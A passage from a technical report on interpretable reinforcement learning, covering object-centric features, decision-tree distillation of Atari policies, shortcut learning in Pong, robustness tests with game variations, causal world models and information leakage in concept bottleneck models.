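These forms are of little use to a reader if the inputs are pixels. The same ball lights up different pixels as it moves, so a tree has to locate the ball before it can compare the ball's position with the paddle's. If the ball can be at 80 heights and the paddle at 70, there are 5,600 combinations, even without horizontal movement. For each one, the tree must determine whether the ball is above the paddle by testing the brightness of individual pixels. With named features, it can just compare the ball's height with the paddle's.

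Logic rules and programs have the same problem, because a condition such as "to the right of" compares two objects, and a list of pixels doesn't identify any objects.

### The complete SCoBots pipeline

SCoBots agents turn frames into a list of objects, the objects into relational features, and the features into an action. A small network first learns from reward to choose the action, and Delfosse and colleagues then use VIPER to distil it into the decision tree that plays the game.

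The stages are separate, so a person can check each one for mistakes. If the agent turns the wrong way, the extractor may have given the wrong position for an object, or the tree may have chosen the wrong action from a correct position.

In Skiing, the agent has to steer between pairs of flags. At one moment, the last test in the tree is whether the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels, and the resulting action is "right". A person can read this as "The left flag is more than 15 pixels to my right, so I go right." This makes sense because the gap between the flags is even further right.

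That sentence leaves out the rest of the path. In a diagram by Delfosse and colleagues, the tree also tests the skier's orientation and horizontal velocity and the positions of the flags before it reaches the last comparison. The short explanation is accurate only when those tests give the same results. To find out when the agent goes right in general, a reader has to collect every path that ends in "right".

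Delfosse and colleagues also tested whether the relational features were necessary by removing them and leaving the agents with only the properties of individual objects. The trees then did worse in six of nine games, while the networks did noticeably worse in only one, Seaquest.

If the features don't include the difference between two positions, a network can easily compute it. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, so a weight of 1 on the ball's height and −1 on the paddle's height gives the difference between them. A standard decision tree can't subtract because it tests one feature at a time. To decide whether the ball is above the paddle, it has to divide the possible paddle heights into bands and use a separate ball threshold in each band. If heights range over 160 pixels and each band covers 10, the tree needs 15 tests to separate the bands and 16 to check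 the ball, whereas a single test would be enough if the difference were a feature. Even with all 31 tests, the tree can be wrong when the two heights differ by less than 5 pixels.

The results for INTERPRETER support this explanation. When Kohler and colleagues allowed only single-feature tests, none of their trees came close to the network's score in Atari games, even with many nodes. Allowing tests on the difference between two features solved much of the problem but created very many possible tests. Seaquest has 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs, and the program ran out of memory. Many features never change during play, such as the horizontal position of a paddle in Pong. Removing these left 54 features and 1,431 pairs in Seaquest.

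### Removing a feature

After reading a tree, a person may decide that the agent should not use some of its features. In SCoBots, people can remove an object, a property or a relation, either entirely or only for one pair of objects, and then train the agent again. Colour, for example, is irrelevant in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones. People can also remove redundant actions, such as "fire" in Pong.

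The stage at which a person removes a feature matters. If they delete only the vertical distance between the two paddles in Pong, the network can recompute it from the paddles' positions. Deleting the opponent from the object list removes its position and all the relations that depend on it. Delfosse and colleagues did this after reading a Pong tree that relied on the opponent's paddle. Even then, the agent may still get some of the same information from other features.

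As in the experiments by Grandien and colleagues, pruning hurt the agent in Boxing, where its score fell from 97 to 69.

### Correcting a value while the agent runs

Sometimes the policy is sound but one of its inputs is wrong. A person can then overwrite that input while the agent is running, as a radiologist can overwrite a concept bottleneck model's mistaken prediction about a bone spur. Researchers call this test-time intervention.

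With a tree, a person can see in advance whether a correction will change anything. Suppose the extractor reports a distance of 12 pixels to the left flag in Skiing and the true distance is 18. Correcting it crosses the last test's threshold of 15, so the answer to that test changes. Correcting 18 to 30 would not change that answer, although it could affect other tests that use the same distance. Correcting a feature that the tree doesn't test on the current path has no effect unless the answer to an earlier test also changes.

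Relational features complicate the method because one mistaken position can affect several of them. In the Pong example from the start of this report, the ball is at (100, 90), was at (96, 88) one step earlier, and is 20 pixels above the agent's paddle. If the extractor reports a y-coordinate of 120 instead of 90, the ball appears to be 10 pixels below the paddle and falling by 32 pixels per step instead of 2. Correcting the ball's position fixes both features because the formulas recompute them from it, while correcting only the distance leaves the velocity wrong. The corrected position also has to stay in the agent's record, or the velocity will be wrong again at the next step.

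A radiologist has time to correct the feature values for a knee X-ray because the image doesn't change, but a person can't check every value in a game that produces many frames a second. Correcting values is more practical in slow tasks, such as choosing an insulin dose, or when a fault persists. If a sensor always reads 5 pixels too low, for example, an engineer can correct all its readings with one formula.

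Delfosse and colleagues changed their agents by removing features and adding rewards, not by overwriting feature values during play. Raman and colleagues did replace feature values, but the simulator supplied the corrections. Their experiments therefore don't show whether people would notice the errors that matter and correct them in time.

### Changing the rules themselves

A readable policy also lets people change how the agent uses a correct value. Bastani and colleagues did this in a simplified Pong, where a wall replaces the opponent and the agent only has to keep the ball in play. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that got a perfect score in 50 test games. The researchers then used the program Z3 to search for any starting position from which the tree would lose.

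Z3 found a losing position: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers examined the decision tree, found a region of states where its action was clearly bad, and added a test at the top that chose a safer action there. They ran the search again, and Z3 proved that no losing position remained among the starting positions their model covered. Each check took less than five seconds.

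The original network didn't have this fault, so the distillation had introduced it. Reading the tree therefore shows a person how the tree behaves, but the network may not behave the same way. That is enough if the tree is the policy that runs. If the network stays in use and the tree serves only to explain it, the explanation can be wrong.

Checking a network in the same way takes much longer. In the standard version of Pong, the researchers calculated how far the inputs could change before the chosen action changed. The calculation took less than three seconds for the tree in each of five states. For a network with the same kind of input, it took between 12 and 649 seconds in four of those states and was still unfinished after an hour in the fifth.

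Other edits correct the agent's goal. In Seaquest, the player's submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game doesn't reward it for each diver it collects. The agents learned to hunt enemies and left the divers under water. Kohler and colleagues edited a 32-node program by adding a first line that sends the submarine up when a diver's horizontal coordinate is above zero. The share of cases in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

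A person can edit a policy made of logic rules by replacing a single condition. In one game, NUDGE learned to avoid bigger fish and eat smaller ones. In a changed version of the game, colour determined which fish were safe, so the researchers replaced the condition "is bigger" with one about colour. Without further training, the edited agent scored 3.26, while a neural agent trained on the original game scored −0.37. The neural agent received no information about the new rule, so this result shows that the policy was easy to edit, not that logic rules generalise better by themselves.

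These edits also change only the readable copy, so if researchers train the network further and distil it again, they have to repeat the edits or build them into the training.

### Writing a reward in terms of features

When an agent pursues the wrong goal, a person can also change what it learns to want by changing the reward. With named features, the extra reward can be a simple sum:

R_extra = Σ α_i g_i,

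where g_i is the value of feature i, and α_i sets how strongly the agent earns or loses reward for it. With pixels, a person would first need a program that recognised the objects.

Delfosse and colleagues used this approach in the game Kangaroo. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor and free her child, but punching monkeys earns more points than climbing. A decision path showed an agent punching when a monkey was less than 7 pixels away horizontally. Such agents scored well without finishing the level.

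The researchers added a reward that depends on which floor the kangaroo is on. The agent earns it for moving her right on the lowest floor, left on the next one up and so on, and earns a smaller reward for moving her upwards. With this guidance, the agent completed the level in 100% of evaluations. However, the reward nearly specifies the route, so the agent had much less to discover by itself. The guided agent also had fewer features and actions than the unguided one, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

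The game Skiing deducts points for every second and gives the reward for passing between flags only at the end, so an agent has difficulty learning which turns earned it. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them and collect that reward at every step.

The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for downhill speed. The guided agent then scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 for the unguided one, −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for a human. Its score was about 83% of the way from random to human play. The feature names made both rewards easy to write but did not prevent the mistake in the first one, which the researchers found from the agent's behaviour.

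Extra rewards can also speed up early learning. An agent that plays Pong at random waits about 2,200 steps for a point. With an added reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, a beginning agent hit a winning shot about once every 820 steps.

### How large a tree can a person read?

All these corrections become harder as the policy grows. *SPOT* (2025) describes a tree of limited size as simulatable and decomposable, because a person can follow each path by hand and understand each test. Neither term specifies a maximum number of nodes. The table shows the sizes researchers reported for several tasks.

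| Task | Method | Nodes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | VIPER | 3 | Perfect |
| Simplified Pong | VIPER | 31 | Perfect |
| Atari Pong | VIPER | 769 | Perfect |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | VIPER | 9,757 | 4,014, against 4,189 for the network |
| Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders | INTERPRETER | 16 | Above the network |
| Six of eight Atari games | INTERPRETER | 64 | Equal to or above the network |

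The Pong figures for VIPER and INTERPRETER are not directly comparable, because VIPER's tree achieved the maximum score of 21, while INTERPRETER's small programs only had to beat a weaker network. The tests in INTERPRETER's programs can also combine two features.

A tree with K final actions has K − 1 tests, so the 769-node Pong tree has 384 tests and 385 final actions. To explain one move, a person needs to follow only one path. If the tree were perfectly balanced, that path would have at most nine tests, which a patient reader could manage. To find an unnoticed fault, the same reader might have to study all 385 paths. Delfosse and colleagues did not report how many nodes their SCoBots trees have, and their diagrams show only single paths. The diagrams are therefore evidence that people can read individual decisions, but not that they can read whole policies.

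Dividing the task can keep policies short. In Tennis, Kohler and colleagues distilled separate 32-node programs for playing above and below the net, and used one test to choose between them. Together the programs outscored a single 64-node program, and a person could consider each situation separately.

Researchers can also prune a tree after distillation. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) does this and measures interpretability by the number of final actions. That number is easy to compute, but it doesn't reflect what the tests mean. For example, the Pong program above has only seven final actions, but one of its tests subtracts a vertical coordinate from a horizontal one.

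Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that the field lacks a clear definition of an interpretable policy, so claims of interpretability depend on the definition each researcher chooses. They compared several forms of policy and found that none offered the best balance of interpretability and performance in every task.

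## Do named features stop an agent from learning shortcuts?

An agent may act for the wrong reason even when a person can read every rule it follows. In Pong, the best-known example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation above 99% between the paddle's height and the ball's. An agent can therefore return the ball by keeping its own paddle level with either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Both rules earn almost the same reward in training, so the reward does not steer the agent toward the rule a person would choose.

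In the earlier Pong example, the ball is at (100, 90), moves 4 pixels right and 2 down per step, and will reach the agent's side at a height of 110. By then the opponent's paddle will also be at about 110, so both rules work. But if the opponent stops moving once it has hit the ball, its paddle stays at 50, the ball's height when it left the opponent's side 20 steps ago. An agent that copies that height misses the ball, because it waits 60 pixels too high with a paddle only 16 pixels tall.

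Delfosse and colleagues found this shortcut both in SCoBots and in agents that learn from pixels. They say nobody had noticed it before, although Pong had been a standard test for over a decade. They suggest that agents rely on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. That may explain the behavior of the pixel agents, but it is less convincing for SCoBots, which received object positions from the game's memory, where a blinking object usually keeps its position.

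### Why importance maps didn't reveal the shortcut

Researchers often explain a pixel agent with an importance map, which colours each part of the screen by how much it influenced the agent's choice. For Pong agents trained with two algorithms, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the agents followed the ball and took account of the opponent, as a good player would.

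Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible. It still moved and returned the ball, so the game was no harder for a player who watched the ball. The pixel agents fell to the level of random play.

An accurate importance map can still mislead people. For example, an agent could use the ball's horizontal position to decide when to move and the opponent's height to decide where to go. The map would correctly highlight both objects, but a viewer couldn't tell what the agent used each one for. Delfosse and colleagues also question whether such maps faithfully reflect an agent's decisions at all.

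The SCoBots tree was more informative because it showed that, in one position, the agent based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This looked odd, so the researchers examined how the opponent moved and found that it follows the ball. When they hid the opponent, the SCoBots agents also fell to the level of random play.

The readable agents had therefore learned the same shortcut as the black boxes. Named features helped people find the fault but did not prevent it. The tree gave only a clue, because it showed one decision in one position, and the researchers needed the experiment to confirm their suspicion. Anyone can run the same experiment on a pixel agent, but a readable tree makes them much more likely to think of it.

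Reading a policy may also fail to show how much it relies on a shortcut. In the INTERPRETER program for Pong in the previous section, two of the seven rows depend on the opponent's height. Both apply only when the ball is further left, towards the opponent, and the other rows use only the ball and the agent's own paddle. The program may therefore depend on the shortcut less than the SCoBots tree did, but measuring how much would require playing it against an opponent that behaves differently.

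### Removing the opponent

To repair the SCoBots agents, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained them. The retrained agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that had the full list, and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

Their success against an invisible opponent is almost automatic, because they never receive the opponent's position. The score in ordinary Pong is more informative. Without the opponent's position, an agent can't aim away from the opponent, but the researchers report that it can win with steep shots that are hard for any opponent to reach. The small difference between 17.5 and 17.2 doesn't measure the value of knowing the opponent's position, because the researchers removed other features at the same time.

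This repair works only if someone notices the shortcut and the agent can do without the misleading feature. In Boxing, for example, the agent needs the opponent's position to land a hit.

### Six ways to show an agent the same game

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent needs named features to avoid the shortcut. Their method, OCCAM, keeps the image but blanks out everything that isn't an object. They compared four versions of OCCAM with ordinary grey pixels and with a list of named features that includes each object's position and size.

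They trained three agents with each type of input on ordinary Pong, and all of them reached the maximum score of 21. Without further training, the agents then played against an invisible opponent and a "lazy" one, which stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The lazy opponent is the cleaner test because all the objects look normal and only their movements have changed. With an invisible opponent, the missing paddle makes the screen look unlike anything in training, and an agent might fail for that reason alone.

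The last column of the table comes from a harder test in which the game had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, as it did during training.

| Input | What the agent receives | Invisible opponent | Lazy opponent | Lazy opponent, with repeated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pixels | The whole screen in grey | not reported | −4.4 | −7.1 |
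| Object masks | Grey objects on a blank background | 21 | 20 | 12.1 |
| Binary masks | A white box for each object | 21 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Class masks | A box for each object, shaded by type | 21 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| Planes | A separate image of boxes for each type of object | 21 | 12.4 | 16.9 |
| Named features | A list of object properties | −20.9 | −21 | −19.3 |

The agents with named features did worst and lost every point to the lazy opponent. Agents with grey pixels lost more narrowly, while those with object masks conceded only about one point. Blüml and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which pixel agents trained on the changed games did as well on them as on the original games. The agents therefore lost because of what they had learned in ordinary Pong, not because the lazy opponent is harder to beat.

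The researchers base their explanation on earlier work on shortcuts, which found that networks tend to rely on the information that is easiest to extract, even if other information would be more useful. How easy information is to extract depends on the form of the input. Image networks first examine small patches of the screen. When the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, a single patch can contain both, but the opponent's paddle is on the far side of the screen. When the input is a list of numbers, distance on the screen doesn't matter, so the network can compare the agent's vertical position with the opponent's as easily as with the ball's.

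This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. The agents with grey pixels also used an image network and still lost, so examining small patches can't be enough. The researchers credit combining that network with masking, but Pong's background is almost plain, so it isn't obvious why removing it should matter so much. A tiny ball may be easier to detect against a blank background. The comparison with named features also changes both the input and the network, because a list of numbers needs a different kind of network from an image.

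Masking also helps less reliably than the score of 20 suggests. With repeated actions, the score for object masks fell to about 12. For binary masks, the 95% confidence interval against the lazy opponent ran from −2 to 20, so the three agents probably learned quite different rules. The learning algorithm also matters. C51 agents, which also learn from pixels, scored 18 against the lazy opponent without repeated actions but only about 1 with them.

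Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents can avoid the Pong shortcut without named features, and they read Delfosse and colleagues as claiming the opposite. Their results support this conclusion, but named features are also meant to let people see why an agent acted, and masking doesn't do that. A network still turns the masked image into an action, so a person can't tell why the paddle moved. In this experiment, the agents trained on the most human-readable input were also the most easily fooled.

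### When agents memorise what they can't see

Masking can also create a shortcut. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and has to avoid the banks. OCCAM removes the banks as background, but agents with masked inputs still scored as well as agents with grey pixels. Blüml and colleagues explain that an agent can learn the river's course by playing the game repeatedly, even if it never sees the banks.

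The researchers then tested the agents with new colours and with a straight river of constant width. The table shows the results for four of the inputs.

| Input | Original game | New colours | Straight river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pixels | 7,849 | 392 | 6,689 |
| Object masks | 7,939 | 7,674 | 2,904 |
| Binary masks | 8,077 | 8,179 | 2,705 |
| Named features | 3,934 | 3,583 | 3,063 |

A straight river should be easier to fly along, and the score of pixel agents trained with DQN, an older algorithm, rose from 8,987 to 13,066. Agents with masks lost nearly two thirds of their score, presumably because they kept steering around bends that no longer existed. Agents with grey pixels lost much less because their input showed the new banks.

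New colours had the opposite effect. The agents with grey pixels lost 95% of their score, while those with masks lost almost nothing. The size of the loss depended on the colours, and with another new set the pixel agents lost only about a quarter of their score.

Ms. Pac-Man gave a similar result. Although object masks remove the maze, agents using them scored 5,880 in the original maze, while agents using grey pixels scored 3,174. In the second maze, those scores fell to 435 and 168. The mask agents had evidently memorized the original maze, and seeing the new maze's walls didn't help the pixel agents either.

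Leaving something out of the input therefore protects an agent only if the task doesn't depend on it. An agent that never receives colours can't learn a shortcut based on them. But if the missing information affects which action is best, the agent may memorise how things usually are, and nobody will notice until conditions change. The abstraction error from the section on choosing features won't reveal this problem if the designer calculates it only from the original game. If the river in that game always takes the same course, for example, the distance flown is enough to determine where the banks are.

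### Easier games, lower scores

Pong might be an unusual case, so Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar failures in other games. They introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, and tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. To make a variation, a program overwrites part of the game's memory during play. For the lazy opponent in Pong, the program keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

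Most of the variations make a game easier or change only its appearance. An agent that does worse in an easier game probably relied on something that the change removed, whereas in a harder game it might do worse only because of the added difficulty.

The researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games, to check that the variations were not harder. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation of it for another 15. The paper reports 128 participants in some places and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions. People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze.

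The table shows average scores before and after four of the changes. PPO and IMPALA are learning algorithms, and the agents trained with them learned from pixels. The last two columns show agents with named features, one using a neural network and the other a SCoBots decision tree.

| Change | People | Pixels, PPO | Pixels, IMPALA | Named features, network | Named features, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
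| Boxing: player turns red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball change colour | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stop moving | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |

Changes of colour had no effect on the agents with named features. This is an advantage, but it might be smaller in practice, because the features came from the game's memory and the extractor never had to recognise a red boxer. An extractor that searches the image for an object's usual colour could fail to find the object if that colour changed.

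Changes to the rules were much more damaging. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. When the cars were stopped, which makes the task trivial, the network with named features went from 31 crossings to none. In Frostbite, the player jumps between floating blocks of ice. When the blocks stood still, both kinds of agent with named features lost more than 95% of their score, probably because they had learned to time their jumps by the blocks' movement.

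Object-based inputs sometimes did worse than pixels. When the two fighters in Boxing swapped starting positions, the PPO agents with pixels still scored 57, but the score fell to −53 with object masks, −65 with binary masks and −35 for the network with named features. Binary masks show both fighters as white boxes, so an agent may have learned to identify itself by where it starts. But the named features include labels for the two fighters, so that network must have relied on the usual arrangement even though it had the information to tell them apart.

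The SCoBots trees, which use named features, lost about 20% of their score on average, less than any other type of agent. They lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. However, some of them had low scores to begin with. In Breakout, for example, the tree kept its full score of 21, while the PPO agents had started at 391. Blüml and colleagues conclude that organising the input by objects helps but is not enough.

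Some drops in score come from the game's reward rather than a misleading correlation. One variation of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and the falling coconuts, so the player can climb safely to the top. People's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, while the PPO agents' fell from 13,525 to zero. The object-based agents also fell to zero. Both kinds of agent had learned to punch monkeys instead of climbing because the reward favours punching, and a different input wouldn't change the reward.

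### A pixel agent that stayed above human level

Results from IMPALA, which trains on many copies of a game at once, complicate the case for named features. Its agents received only pixels, but their average score across the variations stayed above that of professional game testers on the original games. In Pong, they scored 9 against the ordinary opponent and 6 against the lazy one, while the PPO agents' score fell from 18 to −15.

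Large losses do not show in the average, because IMPALA started far above human level in several games. In Breakout, its score fell by three quarters after the colour change, but the remaining 76 points were more than twice the professionals' 30.5. IMPALA lost over half its score in ten of the 15 games.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting experience and its smoother updates may make it more robust. They also say its network is more complex than those of the other agents, but their appendix describes the same kind of network in their PPO agents. Their experiments don't establish which of these differences matters, but do show that in Pong the choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the choice of input.

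The comparison with people also needs care. To calculate how much a player gained or lost, the researchers used

change = [(V − R_V) − (O − R_O)] / |O − R_O|,

where O and V are the player's scores in the original game and the variation, and R_O and R_V are the scores of random play in each. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. The PPO agents therefore went from 38.6 points above random play to 5.6, a loss of about 85%. IMPALA lost about 10%. People went from −15.2 to −12.2, which counts as a gain of 55%, although they still lost badly to the computer.

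People also always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning as they played. The agents had trained on 200 million frames in most cases, and their networks stayed fixed during the tests. Some of the human improvement may therefore come from practice rather than the easier rules. But human practice can't explain why agents score nothing when all the cars have stopped, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact size of the human gains.

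### Adding a causal model

A list of named features contains the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, but not the fact that the paddle follows the ball. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) argue in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that object lists don't prevent the shortcut for this reason. An agent also needs to know what causes each object to move. Unless the ball hits something, its next position depends on its current position and speed, not on what the opponent does. An agent that planned with this knowledge could return the ball even if the opponent stopped moving.

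Their method, COMET, tries to recover such rules from recorded play. It has four steps:

1. Record the game's memory, the screen and the player's actions. The researchers used one game played by a person, about 8,000 steps long.
2. Find the objects on the screen and match each property to a value in memory. COMET does this with symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data. It might find, for example, that the ball's height equals a memory value s₁ minus 14.
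3. Search for a formula that predicts how each of these values changes. If s₁ grows by s₂ at each step, then s₂ must be the ball's vertical speed. COMET adds s₂ to its list and looks for the rule that changes it, until it finds no new values.
4. Ask a language model, GPT-4o, to name each value on the basis of the formulas.

Dillies and colleagues checked the formulas for Pong and Freeway against an existing list of memory locations and overwrote values to see what changed on the screen. In Freeway, COMET correctly found that some cars move only every third or fourth frame, and it identified the counters that control them. It also treated one memory value as the cars' speed because that value stayed at −1 throughout the game, but changing it had no effect on the cars.

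In Pong, COMET correctly recovered the ball's movement but not the opponent's. The opponent's paddle moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, but COMET's formula has the paddle moving at the ball's vertical speed. The two rules agree in the vast majority of recorded steps, so symbolic regression, which favors shorter formulas, selected the wrong one. COMET was meant to protect agents from being misled by this correlation, but its own formula relies on it.

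An intervention would correct this mistake, though more recordings of ordinary play might not. Suppose the ball is well below the opponent's paddle and moving down, and someone changes its speed in memory so that it moves up. Under the true rule, the paddle would keep moving down until the ball was no longer below it, but under COMET's rule it would turn round immediately. Dillies and colleagues made some interventions by hand to check their formulas and plan to build this step into the method. They also suggest asking a language model to choose the more sensible of two competing rules.

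The researchers didn't train an agent with either causal model, so their results don't show whether such an agent would avoid the shortcut. COMET also needs access to the memory of the program that runs the environment. They defend this requirement by pointing out that most agents, even those intended for industrial use, do at least their early training in a simulator.

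## How can one check that the features make the agent understandable?

Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong shortcut by reading a decision tree. They could trust the tree because fixed formulas had computed its features from the game's memory, so "distance between the paddles" really was that distance. When a neural network predicts the features from images, a feature can measure something other than what it is named for, and a person who reads it will misunderstand the agent without noticing. Even if a person reads accurate features correctly, they may still be unable to predict what the agent will do, so researchers have to test people as well as compare the feature values with the world.

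### A value that carries more than its name

Suppose a network looks at the Pong screen and outputs a single concept, "ball above paddle", as a number between 0 and 1. A person would take this number for a probability. In fact, the network has learned to output

ĉ = 0.5 + distance/100,

where distance is the number of pixels by which the ball is above the paddle, and is negative if the ball is below it. The formula applies up to 50 pixels either way. If values above 0.5 count as "yes", the concept is always right, so a test of its accuracy finds no fault.

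The policy has learned to move the paddle up by 100 × (ĉ − 0.5) pixels, where ĉ is the concept's value. When the ball is flying level, 20 pixels above the paddle, ĉ is 0.7 and the paddle moves up the 20 pixels needed to meet it. The concept's name refers only to the direction of the ball, but its value also gives the distance. Researchers call this extra information "leakage".

Suppose a person sees the 0.7 and concludes that the network is only 70% sure the ball is above the paddle. The ball is plainly above it, so they correct the value to 1.0. The policy then moves the paddle up 50 pixels instead of 20. The paddle is only 16 pixels tall, so it overshoots and misses the ball, and the agent plays worse even though the correction was true.

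### Why training produces leakage

A concept's value can leak in this way only if it is soft, meaning that the policy receives the number itself. With a hard value, the policy receives just "yes" or "no". Soft values are common because they make training easier and often improve performance.

Joint training can encourage leakage because it minimises the error of the final output plus λ times the concept error. If the true answer is "yes", a standard concept error is −ln ĉ, which is 0.36 for ĉ = 0.7 and 0.01 for ĉ = 0.99. With λ = 0.1, outputting 0.7 instead of 0.99 adds only about 0.035 to the total. If the information about distance lowers the output error by more than that, training favours the leaky value.

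Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the same effect with two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these concepts don't distinguish them. But the network can give "fur" a slightly higher score than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs, and the next step can identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

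*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* measured how much information a single concept value can carry. Its models graded arthritis from knee X-rays, each using only one of the usual ten concepts. Models that used the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, even though they had to predict the concept from the image. The joint model's error with all ten concepts was 0.42, so a value named after one symptom carried almost as much information about the grade as ten values together.

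Training the concept predictor first, without reference to the final task, reduces this incentive but does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict two concepts from images of handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two outputs. The images contained no fours or fives, so the true answer to both concepts was always "no", yet the second network was right 69% of the time when it should have been right 50% of the time.

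This happens because a network's confidence depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Some digits look more like a four than others do, and this resemblance helps to identify them. In Pong, a predictor trained only on whether the ball is above the paddle will probably be less certain when the two are nearly level. Its output will then rise with distance, roughly as in the formula above, and a policy trained on that output can learn to use the information about distance.

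Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, a model had to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of them. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Given only the true yes-or-no values of the two concepts, the best possible AUC is 0.875, because the answer depends on the third number whenever the first two differ in sign. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a value that carried information only about its own concept would have scored 0.5.

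### What it costs to prevent leakage

The most direct remedy is to train the last step on true concept values and give it only hard values when the model runs. Havasi and colleagues compared this with using soft values on photographs of 200 bird species. The table shows how often each model got all 112 concepts right for a photograph, and how often it named the right species.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
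|---|---|---|
| Soft values, parts trained independently | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft values, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft values, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft values, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard values | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard values, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the model almost never got all the concepts right but still named the species correctly 82.1% of the time. The measure is strict, since one wrong concept out of 112 counts as a failure, but a person reading this model's concepts would often have read something false. The soft models trained jointly or sequentially still named the wrong species when the researchers supplied every true concept, because replacing the predicted values with the true ones removed information that the last step had learned to use.

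The model with hard values scored about three percentage points lower than the best soft model. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of this difference by predicting the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction takes account of the earlier ones. The model can then learn, for example, that an animal with scales doesn't have fur. They report that training took about four and a half hours for the sequential model, compared with about 53 minutes for the soft models.

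The soft models used a simpler final step than the hard ones and trained for fewer passes through the data, which may explain part of the difference between them. On hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from a patient's vital signs, the differences were much smaller, with hard values scoring 46.6% and the best soft model 48.0%.

High concept accuracy also doesn't prove that the predictor uses the right part of the image. In the bird data, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the bird's wings are hidden, so a network can get "black wings" right by recognising a raven. Consistent with this, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* found that the concept "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and not just the wing, although its importance maps may be unreliable. An agent's feature extractor could use similar indirect cues,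 for example by inferring where River Raid's banks are from the distance flown.

Hard values appear to stop leakage in simple cases. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested them on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. A model with soft values was still highly accurate, but with hard values its accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal more about the data than one might expect, so hard values don't guarantee that nothing leaks.

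*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes keeping soft values but adding a training penalty when a value carries information unrelated to its concept.

Some researchers would rather not remove all leakage, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes the view that it is always harmful. Leakage can at least help diagnose inadequate concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest looking for better concepts if soft values predict much better than hard ones.

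### Measuring leakage

A designer who keeps soft values needs to know how much they leak. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the right answer, c the true concepts and ĉ the model's values. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the amount by which the model's values reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the true concepts.

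In the Pong example, suppose the ball is 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 pixels above the paddle, all equally likely, and y is how far the paddle should move. Knowing that the ball is above the paddle leaves five possibilities, or log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that ĉ is 0.7 leaves only one, so the leakage is 2.32 bits. If the network output a hard "yes" instead of 0.7, the leakage would be zero.

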